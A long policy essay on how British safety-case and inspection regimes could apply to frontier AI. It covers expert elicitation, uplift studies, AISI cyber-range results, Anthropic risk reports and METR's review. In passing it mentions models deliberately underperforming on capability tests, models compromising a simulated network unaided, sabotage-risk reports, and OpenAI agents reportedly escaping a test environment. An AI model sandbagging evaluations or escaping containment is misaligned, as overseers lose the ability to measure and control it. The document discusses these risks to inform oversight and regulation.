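For one of the nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues ran a modified Delphi study, in which nine cybersecurity specialists gave estimates with confidence intervals, discussed their disagreements with a facilitator and then estimated again. The specialists disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed one. Their estimates of AI's effect also spread further apart as the benchmark tasks became harder, so they agreed least about the most capable systems, where a regulator would most need agreement.

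The researchers also had language models simulate experts, to see whether this would make the method cheaper. The simulated experts closely matched the humans on probabilities, but when estimating quantities they often predicted a much smaller effect from AI. Their estimate of total risk was lower and less uncertain. The gap between the two groups widened as the tasks got harder. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. An auditor should at least see both sets of answers, because a developer that wanted a low, confident number could use only the simulated experts.

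Nine people is a small panel, and its members can come to agree in a second round because they defer to a confident colleague. A partial remedy is to have the same experts make forecasts that can be checked soon, such as whether a new model will pass a particular hacking test within six months. Their record would give some evidence of whose judgment to trust, though weaker evidence about catastrophes, because someone can predict test scores well and still misjudge what a terrorist group would do with the model.

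### Uplift studies

An uplift study measures how much a model helps people do something harmful. Researchers usually give one group the model and a comparison group only ordinary tools, then compare how well they do at a safe substitute for the dangerous task. This comes closer to answering the question a court would ask than testing the model alone does, because the danger from misuse depends on what people can do with the model's help.

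Small studies can easily mislead, though. Suppose six of 20 novices succeed at a task with a model's help, and three of 20 succeed without it. The model seems to have doubled the success rate, from 15% to 30%, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points worse to 40 points better. The study is too small to rule out a large effect, even though the company could truthfully report that it found no statistically significant uplift. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling from 15%, the company would need roughly 120 people in each group.

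Few developers run studies on that scale. Ziosi and colleagues found that evaluations with representative numbers of human participants are uncommon, and that companies often investigate too little how much models improve people's abilities in high-risk fields. Realistic studies are slow and expensive, and can create security risks. An auditor should ask how large an effect a study could have detected before accepting a finding of no effect. Even a large study can't show how many people would attempt an attack or how many would succeed outside the laboratory.

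### What the open problems review left unresolved

The review by Ziosi and colleagues, led from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative in February 2026, went through each stage of risk management and listed the problems that nobody had solved. Several of them bear directly on the missing probability:

- how to make a risk model comprehensive when risks interact and there is little or no history
- how to combine test results, usage data, incident reports and uplift studies into one estimate
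- how to present an estimate so that people can use it without hiding the uncertainty
- how to add up different risks, and whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

The cost test is harder to apply when a measure may reduce more than one risk. A filter reduces one kind of risk, while a delay for general testing might reduce several, so an auditor who considers each risk separately will undervalue the delay.

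The review also sorts problems into three groups: those where experts lack consensus, such as comprehensive risk modelling; those where AI fits established risk management badly, such as combining evidence; and those where companies don't do what experts already agree on, such as inconsistent use of acceptance criteria. This sorting would help a regulator to be fair, because it is hard to punish a company for failing to follow a method that doesn't exist. But companies often leave out the safety margins that the EU's Code requires, which they could add without a scientific breakthrough.

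The review proposes no solutions, and its 29 authors don't necessarily endorse all of it. Murray, Papadatos and Wisakanto worked on both the review and the workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues, and two of them also worked on the cyber models. Agreement among these publications is therefore weaker evidence of consensus than it looks, and a regulator would have few independent experts to call on.

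### The argument that frameworks imply too much confidence

Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, object to developers going ahead without any estimate of the total risk. Writing in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, they examined frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, published between December 2023 and March 2025. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

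1. A developer lists the dangers it can foresee and tests its model for the capabilities behind them.
2. The list is bound to be incomplete.
3. A test shows the least a model can do, not the most. Later users may get more out of it, and a capable model may deliberately underperform.
4. Safeguards may also fail without anyone noticing.
5. A developer that goes ahead after passing its own tests is therefore assuming that the risk from all these gaps is small.
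6. None of the frameworks estimates that risk or describes a process for estimating it, so the confidence is unjustified.

Collman and colleagues' clearest example comes from Anthropic's March 2025 framework. Anthropic promised a compelling case that it had left no substantial threat unevaluated, but it excluded highly persuasive AI from its commitments because the capability was not understood well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that a lack of understanding can't show that a risk is small. They would accept an argument that the risk was below some stated percentage.

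They want developers to publish the total risk they expect to cause, the reliability of their safeguards, the error rates of their tests, the risk they are willing to accept and how they reached each figure. They answer the objection that people would dispute the numbers by saying that allowing such disputes is largely the purpose of publishing them.

The best objection to requiring a probability is that a number for unknown dangers may have no evidence behind it. A company could write "0.1%" in its framework, and the figure would look rigorous but give an auditor no information. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. ONR regulates nuclear technology, which is far better understood than AI, yet it accepts some safety arguments without risk estimates and judges threats from deliberate attackers qualitatively. It therefore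 seems odd to demand a number for the risk from a model's undiscovered abilities.

This reply shows that a single figure isn't necessary, but it doesn't justify the frameworks. ONR can judge compliance without a number because the operator supplies substitutes, such as independent layers of protection and deliberately pessimistic assumptions. A developer that offers neither a number nor a substitute has still assumed that the gaps are harmless. Some of the figures that Collman and colleagues ask for can also be measured. A developer could train a model to hide a dangerous skill, give the model to testers who don't know which skill it is, and count how often they miss it. This would give an error rate, at least for that kind of concealment.

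Collman and colleagues believe that extinction-level disasters from frontier research are very likely, and most of their critics disagree. Their argument about the gaps doesn't depend on that belief. The argument is partly out of date because several companies have since revised their frameworks, and Anthropic's now includes regular risk reports.

### How quickly evidence expires

Good evidence about a model can also stop being relevant within months. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, and unlike earlier ones, it had no planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that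 two OpenAI models had solved it the first time the institute tested them.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". If the test's designers misjudged how long it would last, a developer's forecast of its next model's abilities also deserves some scepticism.

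The results also show that an older model never succeeded and two newer ones always did, so a test that recorded only success or failure would have given no warning of the jump. Developers should also record how far a model gets through the stages of an attack, since steady progress might reveal that a threshold is close.

The result is unlikely to be due to chance. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 attempts. It is much less certain that the result carries over to real networks. The institute switched off the models' safeguards, and no human or AI team was responding to the attack. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that a misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended, and that one important Windows protection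 was off. But a larger budget or a human guiding the model might have improved its performance. The institute did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so the test cannot replace an uplift study.

In May 2026, the institute's tests supported the claim that models could not break into a well-defended network unaided. By mid-November, when the institute finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra, a developer that had made this claim would have needed to revise it, and a yearly review would have come too late. Risk assessments should therefore expire when something relevant happens, such as a new model passing a test that the assessment relied on, with a fixed date as a backstop. The scenario models by Murray and colleagues can take in new benchmark scores, which helps until a model completes every task. After that, the risk can keep rising without any change in the score.

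### What an auditor can check

An auditor can check how a developer estimated a probability even when nobody can verify the estimate. First, dated records should show that the developer chose the scenarios, the experts and the rule for combining their answers before it saw any results. The auditor can then rerun the calculation and have a second team apply the same method to the same evidence. If the two teams' estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, the developer can't rely on either.

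The range of expert estimates matters more than the central estimate. An auditor should see every expert's figure, including any the developer discarded, and compare the range with the break-even point for each safeguard the developer refused. The auditor should look especially closely at a range that ends just short of the point where an expensive safeguard would become compulsory, or one that is much narrower than the ranges independent experts give for similar questions.

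For each important assumption, the developer should record the evidence for it, how the decision would change if it were wrong, and what would show that it was wrong. For example, "Our monitoring catches at least 95% of attempts by outside testers, and we will withdraw the model if this falls below 90%" gives an auditor two figures to check, whereas "Our monitoring will catch most attempts" is too vague. The auditor should concentrate on the assumptions that could reverse the decision, because a developer can hide one of these among many that make no difference.

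Dissent is the easiest part to hide, because a company can report only the average estimate or leave the dissenter off the panel. The auditor should speak privately to the people who gave the highest estimates and ask whether the written record describes their reasons fairly. The developer doesn't have to agree with them, but it should explain what evidence led it to a different view and whether adopting their figure would have changed its decision. If it would have, someone senior who doesn't gain from an early release should have made and signed the final decision.

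## Writing and reviewing a safety case

Auditors need to find a developer's assumptions, expert estimates and dissenting views in one place to check them. Britain's most hazardous industries record this material in a safety case. Regulators have reviewed safety cases for decades, and a few of the cases made their industries less safe.

### Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry

On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea started a pump without knowing that another crew had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas condensate leaked and exploded, and 167 people died. A public inquiry under Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, reported in 1990 with 106 recommendations. The first was to require the operator of every offshore installation to submit a safety case to the regulator.

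Britain formally introduced safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965, and Cullen later made them central to offshore regulation. HSE took over responsibility for offshore safety in 1991. *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)* (Burger, 2019) says the European Commission later used the British system as a template.

Cullen wanted operators to work out for themselves how their platforms could fail. In a later inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, he wrote that the system ought to make people think "as actively as they can" about reducing risk. Much of the benefit of a safety case therefore comes from the thinking that goes into it, which is hard to audit because an auditor mostly sees the document.

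### What a safety case contains

Nuclear inspectors now work from ONR's *Safety cases*, which replaced two earlier guides in June 2026. According to *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*, ONR kept the standard essentially the same but cut repetition, hoping to make safety cases practical documents again. The table applies the guide's main parts to a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons.

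| Part | What ONR expects | Example for the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The activities covered, the assumptions and any time limit | One model, on the company's own servers, for six months |
| Claim | An assertion that others can verify | A novice cannot get useful help with a weapon |
| Argument | The reasoning that links the evidence to the claim | The filter blocks most harmful requests, and staff suspend users who keep trying |
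| Evidence | Test results, calculations and operating experience | Records of attacks by outside testers, and of how fast staff suspended them |
| Operating requirements | Limits and instructions that staff must follow | Take the model offline if the filter stops working |

The argument is the easiest part of a safety case to leave out. A developer might report that its filter blocks 99% of harmful requests and treat its safety claim as proved. But if each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, a user who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer has to explain what would stop that user before an attempt succeeds.

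ONR does not prescribe a format for safety cases, but it expects operators to be candid about a case's weak points, including any measures that could have addressed them. The only expectation it added in 2026 was that operators disclose any use of AI in drafting the case, building its arguments or analysing safety. AI developers would need a stricter rule, because they could use the model under assessment to help write the case for releasing it.

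### The ALARP demonstration

A safety case can show that a plant is fairly safe without showing that the operator has reduced risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The ALARP demonstration has to cover what further measures the operator could have taken and why it did not take them.

ONR gives inspectors an example of a good process for choosing between options. The operator defines the problem, identifies the people with a stake in it and sets up a study team. The team lists the requirements and constraints, then the options, and chooses the factors for comparing them. It evaluates the options and writes a report, and the operator records the decision and the reasons. If the team rejects every option, it goes back to the requirements and constraints.

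For each option an AI developer rejects, an auditor would need to know how much the option would have reduced the risk, what it would have cost, who rejected it and when. The developer's record should also state what new finding would lead it to reconsider. Otherwise, a developer could reject a safeguard because it worked badly and never look at an improved version.

ONR also expects operators to consider how long each option would take, since a quick partial measure can reduce the risk while work continues on a better one. For example, a list containing only "release now" and "wait" would omit the option of releasing the model to vetted customers during the three months of extra testing.

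ONR says the symptoms of a poor safety case include ALARP arguments that the operator wrote after making its decisions and "bolted on" at the end. Another symptom is an improvement that the operator could easily make now but has deferred to a future plan with no firm date. An auditor can check for both by comparing the safety case with dated minutes and engineering records.

### How a regulator reviews a safety case

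HSE sets out its offshore procedure day by day in HSE's *Framework Diagram* (2021). For a new production platform, it runs roughly as follows:

1. **Initial review (days 2–15).** A manager reads the case and returns it if it has little prospect of acceptance.
2. **Instructions (days 16–30).** Specialists agree which parts each of them will examine.
3. **Specialist questions (days 16–85).** Each specialist reads the assigned parts and sends the operator a written issue for every serious problem.
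4. **Answers (days 17–104).** The operator responds formally. A specialist who is not satisfied can send the answer back.
5. **Recommendation (days 171–175).** Once the specialists have finished their assessments, the assessment manager combines them and recommends acceptance or refusal.
6. **Decision (days 176–180).** A designated decision maker accepts or refuses the case.
7. **Revision (after day 180).** The operator updates the case to include what it told the specialists.

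For drilling rigs and other installations that don't produce oil or gas, the decision comes by day 90. Without the final step, the accepted safety case would still contain the claims the specialists challenged.

Reviewers cannot check everything. ONR's inspectors choose a sample according to risk, and HSE's specialists do not have to reassess material that HSE has already accepted. Suppose a safety case contains 200 claims, one of which is badly wrong. An inspector who picks 20 at random has a 10% chance of finding it. Inspectors therefore have to begin with the claims that could lead to the worst accident if they were wrong, and they need enough expertise to recognise which claims those are.

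Skipping material that HSE has already accepted saves a lot of time when an operator modifies one part of a platform. Doing the same for AI would be riskier, because a new model might run behind the same filter as the last one but be able to help a user disguise harmful requests. The regulator would need to examine the filter again, even though its code had not changed.

Inspectors also question the assumptions behind the evidence, and ONR warns them about expert judgment that nobody has properly challenged. If a developer's testers failed to get past its filter, an inspector might ask how skilled they were, how long they had and whether they could see why the filter refused a request.

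Sometimes one specialist would refuse a safety case that all the others would accept. HSE calls this a "finely balanced decision". Under its procedure, the people involved write down their views, then meet to try to resolve the matter and record the outcome. If they cannot agree, the decision goes to a further stage. This procedure would suit AI, where a panel might have only one biologist, whom the other members could easily outvote on the question they understand least.

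The slow pace would be a problem for AI developers. A nuclear plant normally has a periodic safety review every ten years. Under ONR's indicative timetable, inspectors give their findings about nine months after submission and confirm their view after a year. An AI developer may have replaced its model by then. An AI regulator could save time by reading draft sections while the developer was still training the model, and by settling questions about the company's security and management once rather than separately for each model. It should be more reluctant to shorten the specialists' questioning, because an outsider is most likely to find a mistake at that stage.

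### The Nimrod

The RAF's Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft had a safety case that its owners considered complete. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe in a compartment that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

Charles Haddon-Cave led the official review. His later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), described how the Ministry of Defence had outsourced the safety case to the aircraft's manufacturers. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in it, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation. About 40% of the risks were still open or badly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

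The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books. The review called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". It blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and people wrote the safety case to confirm that assumption.

The review also concluded that a careful safety case would have found the danger and prevented the loss, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. On that view, the fault lay in how people applied the method, and Haddon-Cave still thinks safety cases are invaluable. But the problem also comes partly from the method, because a company using it has to argue for a conclusion it wants to reach. Haddon-Cave warned that safety cases had become self-fulfilling prophecies, in which people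 argued that equipment was safe instead of looking for reasons why it might not be.

The audits did not correct this, because they tended to check whether people had followed the process. Cullen had reported the same fault in the railways in 2001, the year work on the Nimrod case began. A former railway inspector told him that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

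An AI auditor could avoid that mistake by tracing a single danger from the safety case to the live system. If the safety case relies on a filter, the auditor could send harmful test requests to the live system, see what gets through and ask the staff on duty what they would do next. The auditor should also ask whether the staff have read the safety case.

An AI developer whose last five models caused no catastrophe may assume that the next one is safe anyway and treat its safety case as a formality. But the developer's record is much shorter than the Nimrod's, and each new model differs from the last.

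### Attempts to improve safety cases

Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that people would start by thinking about danger. He wanted them to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents. He also endorsed University of York researchers' advice to argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that "the system is safe". The Ministry of Defence later considered and rejected risk cases, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Much of the advice survived anyway, and ONR reproduces his criticisms in its new guide.

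Writing safety cases in-house would solve only part of the problem for AI. Frontier developers already know their models better than any consultant does. The danger is that the people writing the case for releasing a model also built it and want to release it. A developer would need someone other than the writer, with enough skill and independence to challenge the argument.

Safety cases have also become too long. Offshore ones now run to 400 to 800 pages, and very few of the workers they protect will ever read one, according to Hazards Forum's *Risk, Regulation and Innovation*, a summary of a June 2026 meeting of about 30 practitioners. Operators are reluctant to revise a long safety case because revising it reopens questions they had settled.

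HSE's evidence review (Burger, 2019) found that most of the people it consulted still considered the safety case the most effective way to control major accident hazards offshore. But operators already complained that the cases kept growing, and one safety representative called them "almost impenetrable" for workers. The survey groups were small, with 27 responses from operators, 17 from safety representatives and 14 from regulators. Their approval is weaker evidence that safety cases work than a fall in serious accidents would be.

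Hazards Forum describes two better models. The Low Level Waste Repository, a nuclear disposal site, has digital safety cases in which a change to one system carries across to the others. The Sellafield nuclear site presents its evidence at three levels of detail for different readers. One problem with digital cases is that a regulator has to assess a fixed version while the operator keeps updating the live one.

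In July 2026, ONR emphasised that safety cases are primarily for operators and should avoid unnecessary complexity. Simpler safety cases should be more useful, but an auditor still needs the detail, including the rejected options. For AI, a layered safety case is probably the best way to meet both needs. The top layer could be ten pages for the staff who run the model, covering its main dangers and their own instructions, with the full arguments and test records in the layer below. The top layer should also include a short list of the most important rejected safeguards, so that senior managers have to see it.

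### Safety cases for AI models

Researchers began adapting the method to frontier AI in 2024. Buhl and colleagues applied the usual definition of a safety case to the decision to deploy a model. They proposed that each case set out its scope, safety objectives, arguments and evidence. Companies could use such cases to govern themselves, and governments could later require them.

In the nuclear industry, the law and the regulator largely set a safety case's objectives. An AI developer with no such regulator has to choose its own, so it could write a rigorous case for a weak objective. The structure that Buhl and colleagues propose would make that choice visible, which is better than leaving it implicit.

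Anthropic and Google DeepMind put safety cases into their safety frameworks, and the AI Security Institute began publishing templates for them. One template is for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. Developers will find that much harder to argue now that OpenAI's models have taken over the institute's hardest simulated network unaided. Another template is for arguing that a company's controls would contain a model even if it tried to cause harm. This argument could remain usable for longer, but it requires far more evidence about the controls.

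*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by three researchers at the University of York, criticised much of this work in March 2026. Their main objection is that many AI safety cases begin only when the model is finished. The developer tests the model, finds no serious problem and concludes that it is safe to release. By contrast, aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, and test flights supply only part of the evidence.

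ONR's guide shows what starting earlier would involve. A nuclear operator should have an adequate safety case for each stage before beginning it. The table suggests a rough equivalent for AI.

| Nuclear stage | What the safety case should show | Nearest AI stage |
|---|---|---|
| Early design | The main hazards and the approach to controlling them | Planning the model and choosing its training data |
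| Before construction | The detailed design meets the safety objectives | Before the main training run |
| Before operation | The finished plant meets the safety criteria | Before staff use the model, and again before release |
| Operation | The plant still meets them after changes and experience | While people can use the model |
| Decommissioning | Dismantling is safe and the remaining hazards are under control | Withdrawing the model and securing its weights |

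Even a thin safety case would help if written before training, because only then can the developer remove dangerous material from the training data. By the time a finished model reaches a release review, the developer has already rejected that option, perhaps without anybody noticing. A developer could fairly object that nobody knows before training exactly what a model will be able to do, but ONR accepts a similar limitation for new plants, where an early safety case consists largely of intentions and principles.

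The York researchers also found that one of the institute's templates supported a claim directly with evidence, with no argument connecting them. They criticised other work for dividing the safety case into separate parts for each phase of training, which could hide how a decision in one phase creates a danger in another. They want developers to document what they did about each remaining risk and name an owner who decides whether to accept it.

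Their own example is less convincing. Its top-level goal is that the AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", which is close to the claim of safety that their York predecessors had advised against. In another illustration, they say that developers cannot completely design out a model's knowledge of dangerous weapons because the training data is so large, then move directly to safeguards added later. They may be right, but to demonstrate ALARP a developer would need to explain how much of the material it could remove, at what cost, and why it stopped there.

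Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic objection. He thinks safety cases make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. The Nimrod safety case supports his worry about reasoning. But an auditor cannot tell from the evidence alone why the company thought it was enough, and the company could still ignore evidence it disliked. A better safeguard is to have someone other than the safety case's author write the strongest case against release, and to give both documents to the person who decides.

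### What developers' risk reports contain

The documents closest to a safety case that AI developers have published are risk reports, and Anthropic has gone furthest. Its pilot report (Anthropic, 2025) covered the state of risk in early summer 2025. An internal team and METR, the non-profit that surveyed company safety policies, both reviewed the report, including the redacted passages. METR obtained further unpublished evidence as it followed up on the arguments (METR, 2025), and both the report and the review went through several revisions. This process resembles the exchange between HSE's specialists and an operator.

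Anthropic's 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* for its model Claude Opus 4.6 was organised as numbered claims, much like a safety case. One claim drew on experience with earlier models, another on tests of the model's behaviour, and another on the model's inability to undermine those tests. METR reviewed this report too.

Anthropic also published a broader risk report in February 2026, the first under the new policy that dropped its commitment to pause. It assessed several kinds of catastrophic risk based on the models' capabilities and the protections in place. The second report, in August, ran to 186 pages. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers against chemical and biological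 misuse, and revised its view of that risk too.

The disclosure is a good reason to have such reports, because an outsider might never have found the gap. It also shows why the operating requirements in a safety case matter. A developer can test a filter thoroughly before release and still be unprotected if nobody checks that it keeps running.

Anthropic has made outside review a more formal part of its policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has sections on how reviewers are chosen, what access they get and what they should cover. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to help keep the company to its mission, has been able to request a review and approve the choice of reviewer. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* pointed out that the Trust had not requested a review of the August report. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes risk reports but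 notes that they still depend largely on what the company says about itself.

### METR's review of the February report

METR examined the February report's section on automated research, meaning AI that could do the work of scientists or AI researchers on its own. Anthropic concluded that the catastrophic risk from this was very low for Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found that the report's evidence did not adequately support it.

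Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identified several problems:

- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 40% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was 0.1%.
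- Five people first gave other answers. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, which could have put pressure on them to lower their estimates. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it received only summaries of the conversations.
- One of the five never directly answered the question afterwards. Anthropic nevertheless reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.
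- The survey told staff that it would help rule the higher risk level in or out, and one heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see".
- Ruling out full automation does not rule out a dangerous acceleration. AI might run all the experiments while people still chose the direction of research.

A specialist inspector should ask these kinds of questions, and the mistake about the fifth person shows why it is useful to see the underlying records. METR wrote a second version of its review to reflect corrections it expected Anthropic to make, but recommends the original.

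METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence from elsewhere. Its own tests suggested that the model could not automate research in key fields, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that it had. The lack of reports is stronger evidence here than in the similar-looking argument that failed for the Nimrod, because many users would try to automate research and some would boast about succeeding, whereas a fuel leak can go unnoticed until the fuel reaches a hot pipe.

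The review had less force than a regulator's would have. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it did not do so and removed nothing. METR wants companies in future reviews to be able to redact material but not block publication. The model was already on sale when METR began work in March. By the time METR published in May, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report's conclusion nor the review covered.

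In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR itself assessed the risks from internal AI use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with more access to private information and more editorial independence than in earlier work. An assessor that examines all four companies can also more easily notice a safeguard that only one of them uses.

### What is missing from an ALARP demonstration

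Anthropic's risk reports are meant to establish how large the risk is, whereas an ALARP demonstration has to show that the company could not reasonably reduce it further.

METR identified five main claims in Anthropic's case on automated research. They concern what the model can do, how large the risk is and when the company would need to produce a fuller report. In one unusually helpful claim, Anthropic says that the risk would still be very low if every developer had similar models and practices, so it does not use its rivals' behaviour as an excuse. But Anthropic does not claim in any of the five that it considered a further safeguard and had good reason to reject it. METR's criteria did not require this either. They covered whether the information was adequate, whether the reasoning was sound and whether METR agreed.

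A reviewer applying the British duty would also ask about the company's options for reducing risk. For the gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the reviewer would ask whether anyone had proposed sending regular test requests to the live system, and what that would have cost. The reviewer would then ask why the company did not run such tests or, if it did, why they failed to reveal the gap. If nobody had proposed them, the reviewer would ask how the company looks for missing safeguards.

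Timing is another difference. The August report covered the position up to 15 July, and its readers could do nothing about releases that had already happened. Offshore, the regulator must accept the safety case and can refuse. An AI developer could keep publishing periodic reports on its overall risk, but it would also need a shorter ALARP demonstration before each major decision, including whether to use a new model internally.

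Developers will not want to publish the full record of rejected options because it would contain launch dates, costs and descriptions of weaknesses that attackers could use. Anthropic already redacts text from its reports when publication would increase the risk of misuse or reveal sensitive commercial information without enough public benefit. A regulator would therefore need the complete record, while the public version could list each major option and the main reason for rejecting it. An inspector could use an entry such as "three months' further testing, rejected because of cost" to identify which file to request, and the entry would reveal little to an attacker.

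## Inspecting developers and enforcing the duty

Inspectors can demand a company's records on a safeguard it rejected only if the law requires the company to hand them over. British health and safety inspectors have had that power since 1974, and they can also order changes or stop dangerous work immediately. Most of these powers would suit frontier AI, but they apply to people and premises in Britain, and stopping a release is useless once anyone can download the model.

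### What inspectors can do

| Section of the 1974 Act | Power | Possible use with an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Enter premises, question people, inspect and copy documents | Read launch plans and the raw results of filter tests |
| 21 | Serve an improvement notice, which sets a deadline for ending a breach | Require a working monitoring system within 60 days |
| 22 | Serve a prohibition notice, which stops an activity that risks serious injury | Halt a release, or staff use of a new model |
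| 33 | Prosecute a breach of duty, a breach of a notice or a lie to an inspector | Charge a company that released a model despite a notice |
| 37 | Prosecute a director or manager whose consent, connivance or neglect led to the company's offence | Charge an executive who ignored a known fault in the filter |

A prohibition notice is the most useful of these for catastrophic risk. An inspector can issue one if they believe that an activity involves, or will involve, a risk of serious personal injury, without having to show that the company has broken the law. The notice can take effect at once. The company can appeal to an employment tribunal, but it has to obey in the meantime unless the tribunal suspends the notice. By contrast, an appeal against an improvement notice suspends it automatically.

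An inspector judged the corroded stairs to the helideck on Chevron's North Sea installation unsafe and served a prohibition notice. Chevron later had the metal tested, and it passed. In 2018, the UK Supreme Court held that the tribunal hearing Chevron's appeal could take those tests into account. Under the same rule, an inspector could stop an AI developer's release because of a worrying test result, and a tribunal could cancel the notice if better evidence showed that the model had been safe enough.

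Section 20 lets inspectors test a dangerous "article or substance" that they find on the premises, but a model may be neither. An AI law should therefore give inspectors an explicit power to run their own tests on a model, including on a version without its filters. They could do this on the developer's computers, since sending copies of the weights to a regulator would give thieves another target.

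### Fines and personal liability

Courts in England and Wales follow a sentencing guideline and set fines according to how blameworthy the company was, how much harm it risked and its turnover. For a company with a turnover of at least £50 million, fines in the worst category start at £4 million and can range up to £10 million. Courts can go higher if turnover is far above £50 million.

In November 2016 a tram crash in Croydon killed seven people. Almost seven years later, in July 2023, a court fined Transport for London £10 million and the company that ran its trams £4 million. Both had pleaded guilty to failing to protect passengers. If an AI model had been involved, its developer would have replaced it many times by then.

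The guideline also fits catastrophic risk badly. It combines the seriousness of the harm with its likelihood, so a low chance of death falls into the third of four harm categories. The starting point for a fine in that category is £1 million, even for the most blameworthy large company. A court must consider a higher fine if the offence exposed many people to the risk, but the guideline was not written with millions of people in mind. For a developer with a turnover of £10 billion, even a £10 million fine would be only 0.1% of annual turnover, and the EU can fine such a company 30 times as much.

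Personal liability may therefore deter more than the fine. Individuals can go to prison for up to two years for most offences under the Act, and "neglect" covers a director who should have known about a problem and didn't ask. This could make executives read the safety case before signing it, but it could also make them avoid written warnings. For that reason, the law should treat a missing record as evidence against the company, as the reverse burden of proof already tends to do.

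### How a hold point works

A notice works only if the inspector discovers the danger in time. A permissioning regime avoids this problem because the regulator identifies certain steps in advance as hold points, and the company may not take such a step until the regulator has accepted the safety case for it.

A nuclear operator needs a licence, and ONR can use the licence conditions to set hold points, for example before the operator pours the concrete for the reactor building, brings fuel onto the site or starts the reactor. At each hold point, ONR reviews the operator's safety case and issues a formal permission if it is satisfied. An operator that goes ahead without permission breaches its licence, whether or not the step was dangerous. An auditor can check for this breach by comparing the date of the permission with the date the operator took the step.

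The operator remains responsible for reducing the risk so far as is reasonably practicable after ONR grants permission, and can't defend a bad decision by pointing to the regulator's approval.

### Four hold points for an AI model

| Hold point | What the developer would have to show | What the regulator might require |
|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | Expected dangers, the data it will leave out and its security for the weights | Removal of more data, or a pause for tests partway through |
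| Before internal use | How it will contain and monitor the model | No internet access, or fewer permissions |
| Before release | How well the safeguards work, and why it rejected others | More testing, or release only to vetted customers |
| Before publication of weights | The danger once users have removed every safeguard | Delay or refusal |

Someone has to define what counts as a large training run. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) suggest basing the scope of British regulation on the computing power used to train a model. One option is a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations, and another is to cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the computing power used for the largest. A fixed threshold covers more companies every year as computing gets cheaper. A relative threshold continues to cover only the leading models, but a model could drop out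 of regulation while remaining just as dangerous. They expect to need other criteria too, such as dangerous capabilities.

For the second hold point, "internal use" should include any test in which the model can run code or operate other systems. OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026, according to *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee to the AI minister. A rule that applied only once staff began using a model for ordinary work would have come too late.

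Publishing the weights deserves the strictest treatment, because no later notice can undo it. People who download the weights can also remove the filter, so tests of the filter are almost useless for judging the risk. A regulator could require a developer to host the model for six months before publishing the weights and study how people misuse it. That would delay some useful research, and a regulator should allow quicker publication of models far below the frontier.

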